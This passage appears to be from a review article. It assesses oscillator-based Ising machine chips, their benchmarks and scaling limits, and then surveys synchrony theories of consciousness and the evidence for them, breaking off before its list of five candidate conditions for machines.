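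In 2025, *Nature Electronics* published a paper on a later chip called COBI. It has 59 oscillators and 1,711 couplers, one for each pair of oscillators, and runs at just over 5 MHz. According to the University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests*, the couplers use power only when two signals interact. Sapatnekar says the chip needs 8.2 milliwatts with no couplings in use and 10.0 milliwatts with all of them in use. On a chip in this family, the oscillators take up less than 3 percent of the area, and couplers, memory and control circuits fill the rest.

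The newest Minnesota design has five separate cores of 45 oscillators each. *An FPGA-ASIC Co-Design Framework for Capacity-Constrained Physics-based Ising Chips* (Yin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways the chip handles imperfect transistors. For example, each oscillator has its own frequency adjustment, and the chip samples each phase seven times and takes a majority vote. One core uses 24 milliwatts and takes about 77.5 microseconds to load a problem, solve it several times and return an answer.

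The chip's answers were almost always within 5 percent of the best energy found by tabu search, a standard software method. They were within 1 percent of that energy about 80 percent of the time and matched it exactly about 60 percent of the time.

Because each run can fail, engineers usually compare machines by time to solution, the time needed to have a 99 percent chance of at least one success. If one run succeeds with probability p, the number of runs needed is

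n = log(1 − 0.99) / log(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, this takes about five runs, so one core needs roughly 0.4 milliseconds and 9 microjoules to find the best answer to a 45-oscillator problem.

Larger problems have to go through the chip in pieces. A controller picks 45 variables, holds the others fixed, sends the piece to the chip, updates the values and repeats. For a 750-variable problem, an ordinary processor took so long to prepare each piece that the oscillators were idle more than 98 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues replaced the processor with a programmable logic chip beside the oscillators, which kept the active core busy about 62 percent of the time. This cut the time to solution by a factor of up to 46, but both setups used the same oscillators, so the improvement doesn't show whether oscillators beat a digital solver.

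### An emulated oscillator network

Gonul and Taskin (2026), in *An ASIC Emulated Oscillator Ising/Potts Machine Solving Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, designed a digital chip that solves the oscillator equations by arithmetic. It has 400 small processors connected in a king's graph. Each processor stores a simulated phase as an 8-bit number, which gives 256 steps per cycle of about 1.4 degrees each.

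On every tick of a 200 MHz clock, each processor does the following:

1. It reads the phases of its eight neighbours and subtracts each from its own.
2. It replaces the sine of each difference with +1 or −1, which it can read from a single bit.
3. It adds up the results, each weighted by its coupling, and includes a similar term for the injected signal once the phases have had time to settle.
4. It moves its own phase by a small fraction of the total.

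In simulations of the finished layout, a run takes 1,000 steps, or 5 microseconds, and draws 95 milliwatts. Over 100 simulated runs of a 400-point max-cut problem, the average accuracy was 98.4 percent, the lowest was 94.2 percent, and eight runs found the best cut. A graphics processor running the same method took 64 milliseconds.

Gonul and Taskin compare their digital chip with the 560-oscillator chip, which took 50 nanoseconds per run at 23 milliwatts. The oscillator chip was 100 times faster and used about 400 times less energy per run. It was less accurate, at 92 percent on a different problem, and its couplings had only 2 bits of precision. The digital chip's units are 5.4 times larger than the oscillator cells of a similar design, but manufacturing differences and temperature don't alter their arithmetic.

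| Chip | Units | Each can connect to | Coupling precision | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560-oscillator chip | 560 | Neighbours | 2 bits | 23 mW |
| 2022 chip | 1,968 | 8 neighbours | 5 levels | 42 mW |
| 2023 chip | 48 | All 47 others | 4 bits | 16–105 mW |
| COBI (2025) | 59 | All 58 others | About 5 bits | 8–10 mW |
| Five-core chip (2026) | 45 per core | All 44 others | 4 bits | 24 mW per core |
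| Digital emulation (2026) | 400 | 8 neighbours | 8 bits | 95 mW |

### Are oscillators better?

Allibhoy and Pasqualetti write that oscillator Ising machines made from ordinary transistors outperform simulated annealing (a common software method) and quantum annealers in benchmarks. The University of Minnesota reports that COBI used up to 100 times less energy per solution than software, and up to 100,000 times less than a quantum annealer.

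The second figure mostly reflects refrigeration. Sapatnekar puts the annealer's power at 25,000 watts, compared with 0.01 watts for COBI, and the university attributes the annealer's high energy use to its cooling. The comparison with software is more relevant, but it covers only problems that fit on 59 oscillators or split into a few pieces of that size. Bowring and colleagues, who built an eight-oscillator board, cite a projection that a design like theirs would need around 200 oscillators to compete with an ordinary computer.

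Small problems are a weak test because a computer can often solve them by brute force. Yin and colleagues tried ten satisfiability problems, each with 20 true-or-false variables and 91 clauses. Each problem needed 111 spins because the standard translation adds one for every clause. With the faster controller, the time to solution ranged from 0.8 to 53 milliseconds. Twenty variables have only about a million settings, and an ordinary processor could try them all in tens of milliseconds. Max-cut needs no extra spins, and according to Sapatnekar's slides, people consider it the "easy" problem for Ising machines.

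The most practical claim concerns mobile networks. When many phones transmit at once to a base station with several antennas, the receiver must work out which combination of symbols they sent, which is a hard discrete problem. Roychowdhury, in the talk abstract *Oscillator Ising Machines*, reports near-optimal error rates, up to 20 times better than the industry's best methods in some scenarios. This result doesn't show that the gain requires oscillators, since another Ising solver might find the same answers.

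Mathews and Hasler, in *Architectural Considerations for Scalable Analog Ising Machines*, address that question more directly. They used a reconfigurable analog chip to compare oscillators with sigmoid units, amplifiers whose output voltage settles at a high or low level, as in a Hopfield network. Over 11 small max-cut and associative-memory problems, the averages were:

| | Sigmoid units | Oscillators |
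|---|---|---|
| Time to settle | 92 µs | 317 µs |
| Energy | 1.7 pJ | 318 pJ |

The sigmoid units were faster and used less energy than the oscillators on every problem. Mathews and Hasler's explanation is that an oscillator uses power to keep switching even after it has reached a solution, while holding a steady voltage takes little power. They see a possible exception in problems such as satisfiability, which oscillators with more than two phases might represent more compactly.

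The networks had only three or four units, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. A chip designed for oscillators might also narrow the gap. But non-oscillating analog designs are reaching similar sizes. The chip in *A 64-Spin All-to-All CMOS Ising Machine with Landscape Perturbation* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has 64 units that influence one another through currents, with 31 coupling levels. Deliberately disturbing the energy landscape during a run raised its success rate. Its energy to solution was 2.28 nanojoules per "edge-bit". If that counts all 2,016 couplings at about 5 bits each, a solution takes about 23 microjoules. This is the same order of magnitude as the estimate for a 45-oscillator core, though the problems were different.

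Allibhoy and Pasqualetti suggest that analog machines have a deeper advantage because they work with continuous quantities, so the limits that complexity theory sets for digital algorithms do not apply to them in the same way. The emulated network gives a reason for doubt. It found optimal solutions with only 256 possible phases and a crude substitute for the sine, so a continuous phase was not necessary, at least on that problem.

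## What limits the size of oscillator networks

Oscillators are small and easy to copy, but *Perspectives of Using Oscillators for Computing and Signal Processing* argued in 2018 that the connections between them would be the bottleneck. The chips built since then support this. The largest oscillator chip described so far has 1,968 oscillators, but each connects only to its immediate neighbours. Chips that connect every pair have stayed below a hundred oscillators.

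### Wiring

Connecting every pair of N oscillators takes N(N−1)/2 links, or 499,500 for 1,000 oscillators. Each link has its own coupler, wires and a memory cell that stores its strength. A king's graph, where each oscillator connects only to the eight around it, has at most 4N links, or 4,000 for 1,000 oscillators. Doubling the number of oscillators therefore about doubles the chip area of a neighbour-only network and quadruples that of a fully connected one.

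*HETRI* (Efe, Cılasun and colleagues, 2024) compares two chips made with the same 65-nanometre process. One has 1,968 oscillators linked to their neighbours and covers 2.1 square millimetres, while the other has 48 fully connected oscillators and covers 1.8. The designs also differ in other ways, including the precision of their couplings, but the gap in oscillator density is far too large for those differences to explain.

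The sparse chip loses this advantage on a dense problem, because it has to represent each variable with a chain of oscillators that copy one another. *DROID* (2025) gives the requirement as roughly N² oscillators for N variables that all interact. By that rule, 1,968 oscillators can hold about 44 such variables, slightly fewer than the 48-oscillator chip can hold. Quantum annealers with sparse connections have the same problem. *A virtually connected probabilistic computer* (2026) reports that an annealer with about 2,000 units can hold 275 variables if 1 percent of the pairs interact, but only 60 if all of them do.

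Chains also make the search harder. Efe and colleagues note that the strong links holding a chain together make the network settle more slowly, and that the members of a long chain are more likely to end up in different states. *Snowball* (2026) points out that some problems do not fit a given layout at all, however many units it has.

A compromise is to build fully connected tiles with a few links between them. A 600-oscillator chip of this kind settled quickly on good answers but needed repeated disturbance to reach the best ones, because the oscillators in a tile lock into a rigid group that the links from outside are too weak to flip. Efe and colleagues instead propose separate cores with different layouts and a scheduler that sends each problem to the core that suits it. In their emulations, this design finished mixed workloads 2.6 times faster on average than the best chip with identical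 cores.

Many practical problems are sparse. *FPIM* (2023) counts Nd/2 links for a problem with N variables that each interact with d others on average, which is 3,000 links for 1,000 variables with six partners each. The Hoppensteadt–Izhikevich scheme, which couples oscillators by difference frequency, also saves wires but uses up bandwidth.

Digital designs can also share hardware over time. In *Overcoming Quadratic Hardware Scaling for a Fully Connected Digital Oscillatory Neural Network*, Haverkort and Todri-Sanial (2025) gave each simulated oscillator one adder that processes its connections one by one, whereas an earlier design used an adder for every connection. This raised the number of fully connected oscillators on one programmable chip from 48 to 506. The adders need a clock at least 506 times faster than the one that updates the phases, and the chip still stores a weight for every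 connection. The method works only because the phases are numbers that a circuit can fetch in turn. Physical oscillators act on one another continuously, so each pair needs a path that is always there.

### Frequency mismatch

No two manufactured oscillators have exactly the same natural frequency, and locking can correct only a limited difference. *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics* illustrates the spread in transistor circuits with simulations in which a coupler's delay, about 10 picoseconds, varied by roughly 4 percent from copy to copy.

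Suppose that the inverters in a ring oscillator vary by 3.7 percent. In a ring of five, some of the errors cancel, and the frequency varies by 3.7/√5, or about 1.7 percent. If the errors follow a bell curve and every ring has to lock to a signal at the average frequency, the number that fail depends on the largest error that locking can correct:

| Largest correctable error | Unlocked, out of 1,000 | Unlocked, out of 100,000 |
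|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 317 | 31,700 |
| 3.4% | 46 | 4,550 |
| 5.1% | 3 | 270 |
| 6.8% | Usually none | 6 |

A larger network contains more extreme devices, so it needs either stronger coupling or more uniform parts. Even one unlocked oscillator can do disproportionate harm, because its phase keeps drifting. Its output bit then depends on when the circuit reads it, and it keeps disturbing its neighbours. Oscillators that lock still have a steady phase error. Vanadium dioxide devices are much harder to lock because small differences in threshold change their periods so much.

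Wang and Roychowdhury (2017), in *Oscillator-based Ising Machine*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They simulated 2,000 oscillators on a standard max-cut problem with 19,990 links and ran it 100 times. The average cut was 13,253 links with identical oscillators, 13,249 with a 1 percent spread in frequency and 13,252 with a 5 percent spread. But the coupling on each link rose during the run to 160 times the 5 percent spread. The result shows that a frequency spread is harmless when the coupling is much stronger, but it doesn't show that a chip with weak coupling could tolerate a 5 percent spread.

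Their argument about manufacturing flaws is stronger. Some Ising machines use memory cells as spins, and manufacturing flaws bias many of those cells toward 0 or 1. An oscillator locked to a signal at twice its frequency has no such bias, because its two stable phases differ only by a shift in time.

The usual remedies are stronger coupling and a separate frequency adjustment for each oscillator, which the Minnesota five-core chip has. But stronger coupling can stop the oscillation in vanadium dioxide circuits. Connections can also prevent oscillation. Bowring and colleagues built an eight-oscillator board in which stray capacitance kept some oscillators from starting until the team soldered on extra resistors.

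### Phase noise

Noise makes each cycle slightly too long or too short. Nothing in a free-running oscillator corrects its phase, so these errors add up as a random walk, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of cycles. With an error of 1 percent per cycle, or 3.6 degrees, the phase is typically off by 36 degrees after 100 cycles. After 625 cycles it is typically off by 90 degrees, and a reading of 0 or π is little better than a guess.

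Locking stops the growth. If the coupling removes a tenth of the accumulated error in every cycle, the same noise leaves the phase only about 8 degrees off, however long the oscillator runs. Occasionally, though, a run of errors in one direction carries the phase over to the other stable value. Dutta and colleagues measured how often this happened in a vanadium dioxide oscillator with a double-frequency signal. The average time between flips fitted

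τ = ατ₀ e^(E/η)

where τ₀ is the oscillator's period, E is the height of the barrier between the two phases, η is the strength of the noise and α is a fitted constant. A stronger injected signal raises the barrier. If α is 1, a barrier 5 times the noise gives a flip about every 150 cycles, and one 10 times the noise gives a flip about every 22,000.

Miniaturization makes the problem worse because small oscillators store little energy. According to *Perspectives of Using Oscillators for Computing and Signal Processing*, a small spin-torque oscillator stores only hundreds of times the typical energy of thermal motion, so heat can still disturb its waveform. The survey recommends designs that use average phases or frequencies, rather than designs that need one oscillator to keep its phase for a long time.

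Some noise helps optimization because it can push a network out of a shallow minimum in the phase energy. When Wang and Roychowdhury removed the noise from their 2,000-oscillator simulation, the average cut fell from 13,253 to 13,203. *Ising Machine Based on Electrically Coupled Spin Hall Nano-Oscillators* (2021) also found in simulation that thermal noise made the best answer more likely at every coupling precision tested.

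Too much noise is harmful. *A Probabilistic Behavioral RTL Simulation Framework for Probabilistic Compute Fabrics* describes a simulated 66-variable chip with random variations in the coupler delays. On one test problem, the noiseless run reached an energy of −1,527, compared with −2,156 for the best software solution. With 2 percent variation, the average improved to −1,648, and 81 percent of runs beat the noiseless one. With 5 percent, just over half of the runs still beat it, but the others were bad enough to make the average worse.

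A designer therefore has to find the right noise level. Mys, Verschaffelt and Van der Sande (2025), in *Predicting the optimal noise strength for solving optimization problems*, found that a well-chosen level shortened analog Ising machines' time to solution by several orders of magnitude, and that they could predict a good level from the problem's connections and coupling strengths. *Adaptive Ising machine based on phase-locking of an auto-oscillator* (2025) describes how to adjust the effect of noise during operation. In its simulations, a spin-torque oscillator received one signal near its own frequency and another near twice that frequency. Changing the signals' relative strengths and frequencies moved the oscillator smoothly between steady locking and random flips.

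### Delay

A coupling signal takes time to arrive, so the receiving oscillator responds to its partner's earlier phase. The phase lag is 360° × fτ, where f is the frequency and τ the delay. The 10-picosecond coupler delay causes a lag of about 4 degrees at 1 GHz, which hardly matters. At 26 GHz, the frequency of the large spin Hall arrays, the lag would be about 95 degrees. González and colleagues warn that in gigahertz networks, links of different lengths can add considerable delays and create unintended couplings.

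Even without a delay, real circuits add the unwanted push that Cheng and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis, which moves both oscillators the same way. Its size depends on the sender's waveform and on when in its cycle the receiver is sensitive. If both vary as simple sine waves, the coupling has the form

dφᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ Γ(φᵢ − φⱼ)

Γ(x) ∝ sin δ sin x − cos δ cos x

where δ is the angle between the sensitivity curve and the waveform. The sin x term is the intended coupling. The cos x term is the unwanted push, which is the same for both oscillators because cos(−x) = cos x. Only at δ = 90° does the unwanted term vanish.

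A delay τ at frequency f adds 360° × fτ to δ, so it can either disrupt the intended coupling or restore it. In a link that starts at 90 degrees, an extra lag of 90 degrees leaves only the unwanted term, and a lag of 180 degrees reverses the coupling, so that oscillators meant to run in phase end up in antiphase. If a circuit's own δ is 30 degrees, the intended term has a strength of 0.5 and the unwanted one 0.87. Delaying the signal by 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle (167 picoseconds at 1 GHz), brings δ to 90 degrees and restores the intended coupling to full strength.

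Real waveforms also contain harmonics, which are components at whole-number multiples of the basic frequency. The same delay shifts the second harmonic by twice the angle and the third by three times, so no single delay suits them all. Cheng and colleagues derive the best compromise delay, which improved max-cut results in four layouts, for circuits built from coils and capacitors as well as for rings. They also show mathematically that a periodically varying delay could remove the unwanted part completely, if someone can find a suitable pattern.

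The remedy uses the same delay for every link, so a large chip would also need its links to match. *DROID* reports that a regular layout, with every coupler in an identical cell, can make the couplings uniform in a fully connected array.

### Coupling precision

The COBI chip can set each coupling to one of 29 whole-number levels, from −14 to +14, but the values in real problems rarely fit such coarse steps. In *Extractive summarization on a CMOS Ising machine*, Zeng, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the chip to summarize news articles by picking six sentences that were relevant but did not repeat one another. Each sentence had a bias, and each pair of sentences had a coupling. For 20-sentence texts, the biases were typically around 3.85 and the couplings around 0.52. Scaling the biases to fit the chip put the couplings between about 1.8 and 1.98, so they all rounded to 2 and the differences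 in how much the sentences overlapped were lost.

Each summary's score ranged from 0 for the worst possible choice of sentences to 1 for the best. In software tests, rounding the numbers to 6 bits, or about 64 levels, lowered the average score from above 0.99 to 0.66.

Three changes recovered much of the loss. Adding the same constant to every sentence's relevance does not change which six are best, but it brought the biases closer in size to the couplings and raised the 6-bit score to 0.74. Choosing ten sentences first and then six of those raised the median at the chip's own precision from 0.75 to 0.83. Finally, the team rounded the numbers up or down at random, solved the problem many times and kept the best result. After 50 solves, the real chip averaged 0.928, compared with 0.935 for tabu search using the same coarse numbers.

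Another remedy splits each coefficient into digits. In *Multi Digit Ising Mapping for Low Precision Ising Solvers* (2024), hardware whose coefficients run from −7 to +7 can represent values from −511 to +511 with three base-8 digits. González and colleagues caution that the number of spins can grow exponentially when extra spins are used to make up for low precision. Hardware with finer coefficients is possible on a small scale. Bowring and colleagues' board has 257 resistance steps for each coupling, but it needs seven separate chips to connect eight oscillators.

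### Readout and control

A circuit can read a two-phase oscillator just by comparing it with a reference signal. The 66-variable chip uses the same seven-sample vote as the five-core chip. Magnetic oscillators are harder to read because their signals are weak and need amplifiers. If a network's answer is a continuous phase, it also needs a circuit to measure that phase.

The double-frequency reference has to reach every oscillator at the same phase. Most chips receive it from an external source, which is harder on larger chips. Sica and Taskin (2026), in *ROA-Based Subharmonic Injection Locking for Oscillator-Based Ising Machines*, simulated two ways of generating it on the chip for a network of 324 oscillators. The first used five small ring oscillators, which drew only 6 of the chip's 468 milliwatts, but a 5 percent change in supply voltage shifted their frequency so much that the network's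 phases no longer settled at two values. Accuracy fell from 94 to 78 percent. The second used four larger oscillators locked to one another, each with a wave travelling round a loop of wire. It kept accuracy at 93 percent or more through changes in voltage, temperature and manufacturing. It drew 33 of 502 milliwatts, and its wire loops span more than 0.4 square millimetres, although other circuits can occupy some of the space between them.

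The digital computer is usually the largest overhead. On the board that Yin and colleagues built, the oscillator chip draws 24 milliwatts, about an eighth of the board's average of 204, which includes the controller that prepares the problems. In the summarization work, the chip's share of the energy is even smaller. The chip uses about 5 microjoules per solve (200 microseconds at 25 milliwatts), and an ordinary processor then uses about 380 microjoules to score the answer (19 microseconds at an assumed 20 watts).

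Computers also do most of the learning, as in the vowel experiment. A small dedicated circuit could take over many of the processor's tasks, so these overheads are not fundamental, but figures for the oscillators alone do not include them.

### How large each kind of network has become

Claims about record sizes can refer to very different achievements. Oscillators can synchronize without anyone being able to adjust how they affect one another. Programming a network means setting its couplings separately, and solving a problem also requires a way to enter it and read the answer. These are the largest numbers of physical oscillators for each:

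| Technology | Synchronized | Separately programmable couplings | Solved a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin Hall oscillators | 105,000 | None | 4 |
| Magnetic tunnel junctions | 8 | None | 4 |
| Vanadium dioxide | 9 | 4, not yet reprogrammed | 9 |
| Coils and capacitors | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Ring oscillators, neighbour links | 1,968 | 1,968 | 1,968 |
| Ring oscillators, every pair linked | 66 | 66 | 66 |

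The figure of four spin Hall oscillators comes from a 2024 comparison by González and colleagues, who list 16 for simulations. They say that controlling individual couplings is an unsolved engineering problem, and that an oscillator in a square array can affect at most about eight neighbours because the interaction fades quickly with distance. The synchronization of 105,000 oscillators is therefore little evidence of how large a useful magnetic computer could be.

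Even the figures in the last column overstate the chip's practical capacity, since most of the problems were random test cases. In article summarization, which is closer to a practical task, the chip handled at most 20 sentences at a time. The chip took 16.6 milliseconds on average to reach a good summary of a 20-sentence text, compared with 22.2 milliseconds for tabu search and 50.9 milliseconds for a brute-force method on an ordinary processor.

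Digital hardware has reached larger sizes. *ODEONN* (2026) describes a programmable chip that computes the phases of 512 virtual oscillators, with accuracy within 2 percent of full-precision software on four kinds of task. Digital Ising machines without oscillators are larger still. *A 28nm 27,648-Spin Multichip Digital Ising Accelerator with Pegasus Connectivity* (2026) describes one that joins four chips with 6,912 spins each. These machines avoid frequency mismatch and phase noise but still face the wiring problem, and the 27,648-spin machine also links each spin to only a small set of others.

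## What synchrony theories require of a physical system

Engineers can lock huge arrays of magnetic oscillators to one rhythm, and digital chips can compute the phases of simulated ones. Whether either is relevant to consciousness depends on what synchrony theories require. These theories are mostly about brains, so they seldom specify what a machine would need.

Synchrony theories also differ in how strong their claims are. Synchrony is a correlate of consciousness if the two tend to occur together, for whatever reason. It is necessary if consciousness never occurs without it, and sufficient if it guarantees consciousness.

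### Binding at 40 Hz

When someone watches a friend talk, some neurons respond to the movement of the face, others to its colour and others to the words. These neurons are in different parts of the brain, yet the person experiences one talking friend. The binding problem is the question of how the brain links these features. Permanent connections can't fully explain it, because people recognize combinations of features they have never encountered before.

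In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), Crick and Koch proposed that attention links neurons by making them fire at nearly the same times, probably in a rhythm of 40 to 70 Hz. This rhythm would activate working memory, which holds a few items for several seconds. They relied partly on recordings from the visual cortex of cats, made by a group that included Wolf Singer and Andreas Engel. Two neurons 7 millimetres apart fired more synchronously, at about 50 Hz, when a single bar moved across the cat's view than when two shorter bars did. Most of the cats in such experiments were lightly anaesthetised, which is awkward for a theory of awareness, although alert cats show similar rhythms.

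In Crick and Koch's proposal, synchrony is necessary for "working awareness", the awareness of an object that someone is attending to. They tentatively added a "fleeting awareness" of everything else in view, which would not need binding by synchrony. Their main requirement was correlated firing, and oscillation seemed the easiest way to get it. Spikes that arrive together affect the receiving neuron more strongly than the same number spread out in time.

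But synchrony can mark neurons as belonging together only if the brain has already worked out which ones do, and Crick and Koch admitted that working this out is probably hard. In their critical review *Synchrony Unbound*, Shadlen and Movshon (1999) point out that each visual neuron would have to carry separate signals for how well the stimulus matches the features it responds to and which group it belongs to. An oscillator memory has an easier task because its couplings already contain the groupings.

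In *A framework for consciousness*, Crick and Koch (2003) no longer hold that 40 Hz synchrony is sufficient for consciousness. They describe a competition among coalitions, which are groups of neurons that keep one another active, and the winner determines what a person is conscious of. They think synchrony probably helps a new coalition win. A coalition might not need that help if it has already won or has no rivals, as when it responds to a single bar in an empty scene. If so, synchrony is not strictly necessary for consciousness either.

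### Synchrony between distant areas

Singer, who continued to give synchrony a central place, explains in *The contribution of the neurosciences to theories of consciousness* how phase could control which neurons communicate. A neuron in a rhythmic network is easy to excite at one point in the cycle and hard to excite half a cycle later, when inhibition is strong. At 40 Hz, half a cycle is 12.5 milliseconds, so a signal that arrives that late may have little effect. A brain could open or close the connection between two areas by adjusting their relative phase, without changing any synapse. Hoppensteadt and Izhikevich suggested that brains might do the same by changing frequency.

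Singer links consciousness to how extensive, precise and stable synchrony is, not to its mere presence, because oscillation and synchrony are so common in the brain. In his theory, experience arises only when widely distributed information becomes part of one coherent state. Long-range synchrony is therefore close to a necessary condition, but Singer gives no figures for how much is enough. Earlier papers were more cautious. Engel and colleagues (1999), in *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?*, wrote that synchrony "may be one of the necessary conditions" for awareness. Engel and Singer (2001), in *Temporal binding and the neural correlates of sensory awareness*, suggested that synchrony precise to within milliseconds "may be crucial".

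The best evidence comes from experiments in which people see a stimulus only some of the time. In 2007 Lucia Melloni, Singer and others showed people words, hid some of them with masking images, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Local synchrony was similar whether or not people saw the word, but seen words also produced a brief burst of gamma-range synchrony (above about 30 Hz) between distant recording sites about 180 milliseconds after they appeared. Other researchers showed people two targets in quick succession, the second of which is often missed, and found more long-range synchrony when people noticed it.

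When Raphaël Gaillard and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2009 with electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, long-range synchrony appeared later, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, and in the slower beta range (roughly 13 to 30 Hz). Singer thinks their electrodes may have been in the wrong places to pick up an earlier burst.

The burst is also very short. *Is gamma band synchrony sufficient and necessary for consciousness?*, a commentary on Singer's work, objects that if gamma synchrony were the main correlate of awareness, it would last as long as the person was aware of the word. Singer suggests that gamma bursts bring in new contents, which slower theta rhythms (around 4 to 8 Hz) then maintain. This is plausible, but it means no single rhythm lasts throughout the experience.

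The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás gave the 40 Hz rhythm a different role. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, exchanges signals with the cortex in loops. In Llinás's theory, some of these loops carry what the senses detect, while a more diffuse set ties the activity together in time. A conscious moment occurs when the two coincide in the cortex. In 1993 Llinás and Urs Ribary reported magnetic recordings that showed 40 Hz activity during both waking and dreaming, but sounds reset the rhythm only during waking. Llinás took dreaming to be the same basic state as waking, with the senses largely shut out. In his theory, the rhythm is part of consciousness itself, and the senses only shape it.

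### Rhythms in flies

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) conjectures that felt experience depends on the combination of two features of nervous systems, synaptic signaling between cells and large-scale electrical rhythms that spread across the whole system. The rhythms involve ions moving back and forth across cell membranes, often too weakly to make a cell fire, so they are partly distinct from the cells' firing. On this view, an artificial system would need something physically similar to this combination, as well as a point of view, which animals get from sensing and acting.

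Part of the case rests on what experience is like. At any moment, a person may be attending to one thing while mood, tiredness, background noise and the feel of the body also affect the experience. Godfrey-Smith argues that we would expect this if many influences modify a single large pattern of activity. The resemblance is suggestive, but it isn't enough to show that a system has experiences, because many influences also act at once on the weather, which is not usually thought to have them.

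The more concrete evidence comes from fruit flies, whose brains have around 200,000 neurons. In 2003 Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape through a fly's field of view and recorded a 20 to 30 Hz rhythm and a slower wave in its brain. The fast rhythm changed with the object's shape and with reward, but not with its brightness contrast with the background. The slower wave showed the opposite pattern. In a sleep-like state the fast rhythm became much weaker, but the slow wave did not. The fast rhythm therefore seemed to reflect attention to objects, not just light reaching the eye.

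In 2020 Martyna Grabowska, van Swinderen and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. When a fly attends to an object, that object's flicker rate shows up in the fly's brain activity, so the team could tell which object the fly was attending to. Flies usually prefer larger objects. The team then associated the small object with reward by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the brain. After that, the flies attended to the small object more often, and their brains' own fast rhythm locked to the timing of its flicker.

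In both experiments the researchers changed what the fly was attending to and observed the rhythm. It would be better evidence that the rhythm has an effect if they had changed the rhythm and observed the fly. Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, concedes this and cites human studies that come closer. People did better on memory tasks when researchers used a device on the scalp to make a slow brain rhythm more synchronized. This is evidence that a rhythm can affect memory, but not that it affects experience. It is also uncertain whether a fly that pays attention feels anything.

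The philosopher Ned Block has objected that electric lights flicker at many frequencies and might well disturb the brain's rhythms. If those rhythms mattered much to experience, he argues, people should have noticed the effects. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

### Resonance and electromagnetic fields

Hunt and Schooler (2019), in *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem*, begin with panpsychism, the view that all matter has at least a trace of mind. They propose that tiny minds combine into a large one through shared resonance, which they use as another word for synchrony. In their account, when parts of a system oscillate together, they exchange more information more quickly and become a single, richer mind.

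In this theory, everything is already conscious to some degree, so consciousness does not require synchrony. Synchrony makes small minds combine, and the theory comes close to treating it as sufficient for that. The theory is therefore very permissive, and taken literally it seems to imply that Huygens's two clocks have a minimal joint mind. Hunt and Schooler say that a combined mind's boundaries depend on the speed and frequency of the links between its parts, which could perhaps exclude some cases. But the theory depends mostly on panpsychism, which they adopt because they find it plausible, without claiming definitive evidence for it.

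Hunt and Schooler call theirs a field theory, meaning one that locates consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field rather than in the neurons that produce it. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden, an editor of *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness* (Hunt, Jones and colleagues, 2024), identifies consciousness with the part of the field that can influence the neurons controlling action. Synchrony matters in his theory because it strengthens the field. If 10,000 neurons produce equal signals, the total is 10,000 times as strong as one signal when they are in phase, but typically only about 100 times as strong when their phases are random.

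Susan Pockett goes further in *The Nature of Consciousness*, predicting that the right patterns in an electromagnetic field will be conscious "whatever generates them". If she is right, a machine that produced those patterns would be conscious even if it had no neurons and its parts did not influence one another.

A common objection is that the brain's fields are too weak to matter. In an article for Nautilus, Hunt asked Koch about this, and Koch replied that on the timescale of consciousness neurons affect one another through spikes and the chemicals that spikes release. He compared brain rhythms to the sounds of a beating heart, which doctors use to diagnose disease, though there is no evidence that the body uses them for anything. Koch did allow that how much rhythms affect the firing of neurons is an open question.

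Wolfgang Klimesch, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, told Nautilus that Koch is right about a single oscillation, but that many weak oscillators in synchrony can exert a strong and selective force. The calculations above show that synchrony makes a field much stronger, but not that the field becomes strong enough to affect neurons.

The best evidence on that point comes from Dominique Durand's team at Case Western Reserve University. In 2019 they reported that slow waves, below 1 Hz, in mouse hippocampal tissue could trigger activity in neurons that had no synaptic connection. Koch doubts the statistics and the size of the effect. Even if other laboratories confirm the result, it comes from very slow waves in isolated tissue, so it is weak evidence about faster rhythms in a waking brain. A field could also influence neurons without being conscious.

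### By-product or mechanism?

Godfrey-Smith reports that many neuroscientists think brain rhythms are a by-product, which he compares to the hum of an old computer. Neurons may oscillate just because of how cells work, and coupled oscillators tend to synchronize whether or not their synchrony has a use. A milder view is that the rhythms help regulate brain activity but add nothing to thoughts or feelings. If either view is right, building such rhythms into a machine would not help make it conscious.

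Several findings count against the simplest claims for gamma rhythms. Gamma synchrony can persist or increase under anaesthesia, in early dreamless sleep and during seizures, so it is not sufficient for consciousness. People also do not need a distinct gamma rhythm in the visual cortex to see. Striped patterns reliably produce one, but many natural images that people recognize easily do not.

Gamma activity can also reflect processing that comes before awareness. Singer describes an experiment on patients with electrodes over the visual cortex. Improving the images of faces and letting the patients become familiar with them beforehand both helped the patients see the faces, but only the better images strengthened the local gamma response. These results count less against Singer's own theory, which concerns precise synchrony over long distances.

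In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large collaboration, published an adversarial test of two leading theories of consciousness, in which supporters of the rival theories agreed in advance on what each one predicted. The Templeton World Charity Foundation launched the programme behind the test in 2019 (Hunt, Ericson and Schooler, 2022, *Where's My Consciousness-Ometer?*). According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it is available throughout the brain, and long-range synchrony is one sign of this. According to integrated information theory, which Koch supports, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole.

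The consortium recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as the image was visible. The team did not find this, but did find synchrony between frontal and early visual areas that depended on what people were looking at, which fits workspace theory better. However, workspace theory also predicted a burst of frontal activity when the image disappeared, and this was mostly absent.

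Neither theory defines consciousness as synchrony, so the test did not refute the synchrony theories. The electrodes inside the skull also covered only part of the back of the cortex and may have missed synchrony there. Still, the negative result is some evidence against any theory that requires steady synchrony in that region throughout an experience.

### Five candidate conditions

The theories suggest five conditions that a machine might have to meet:

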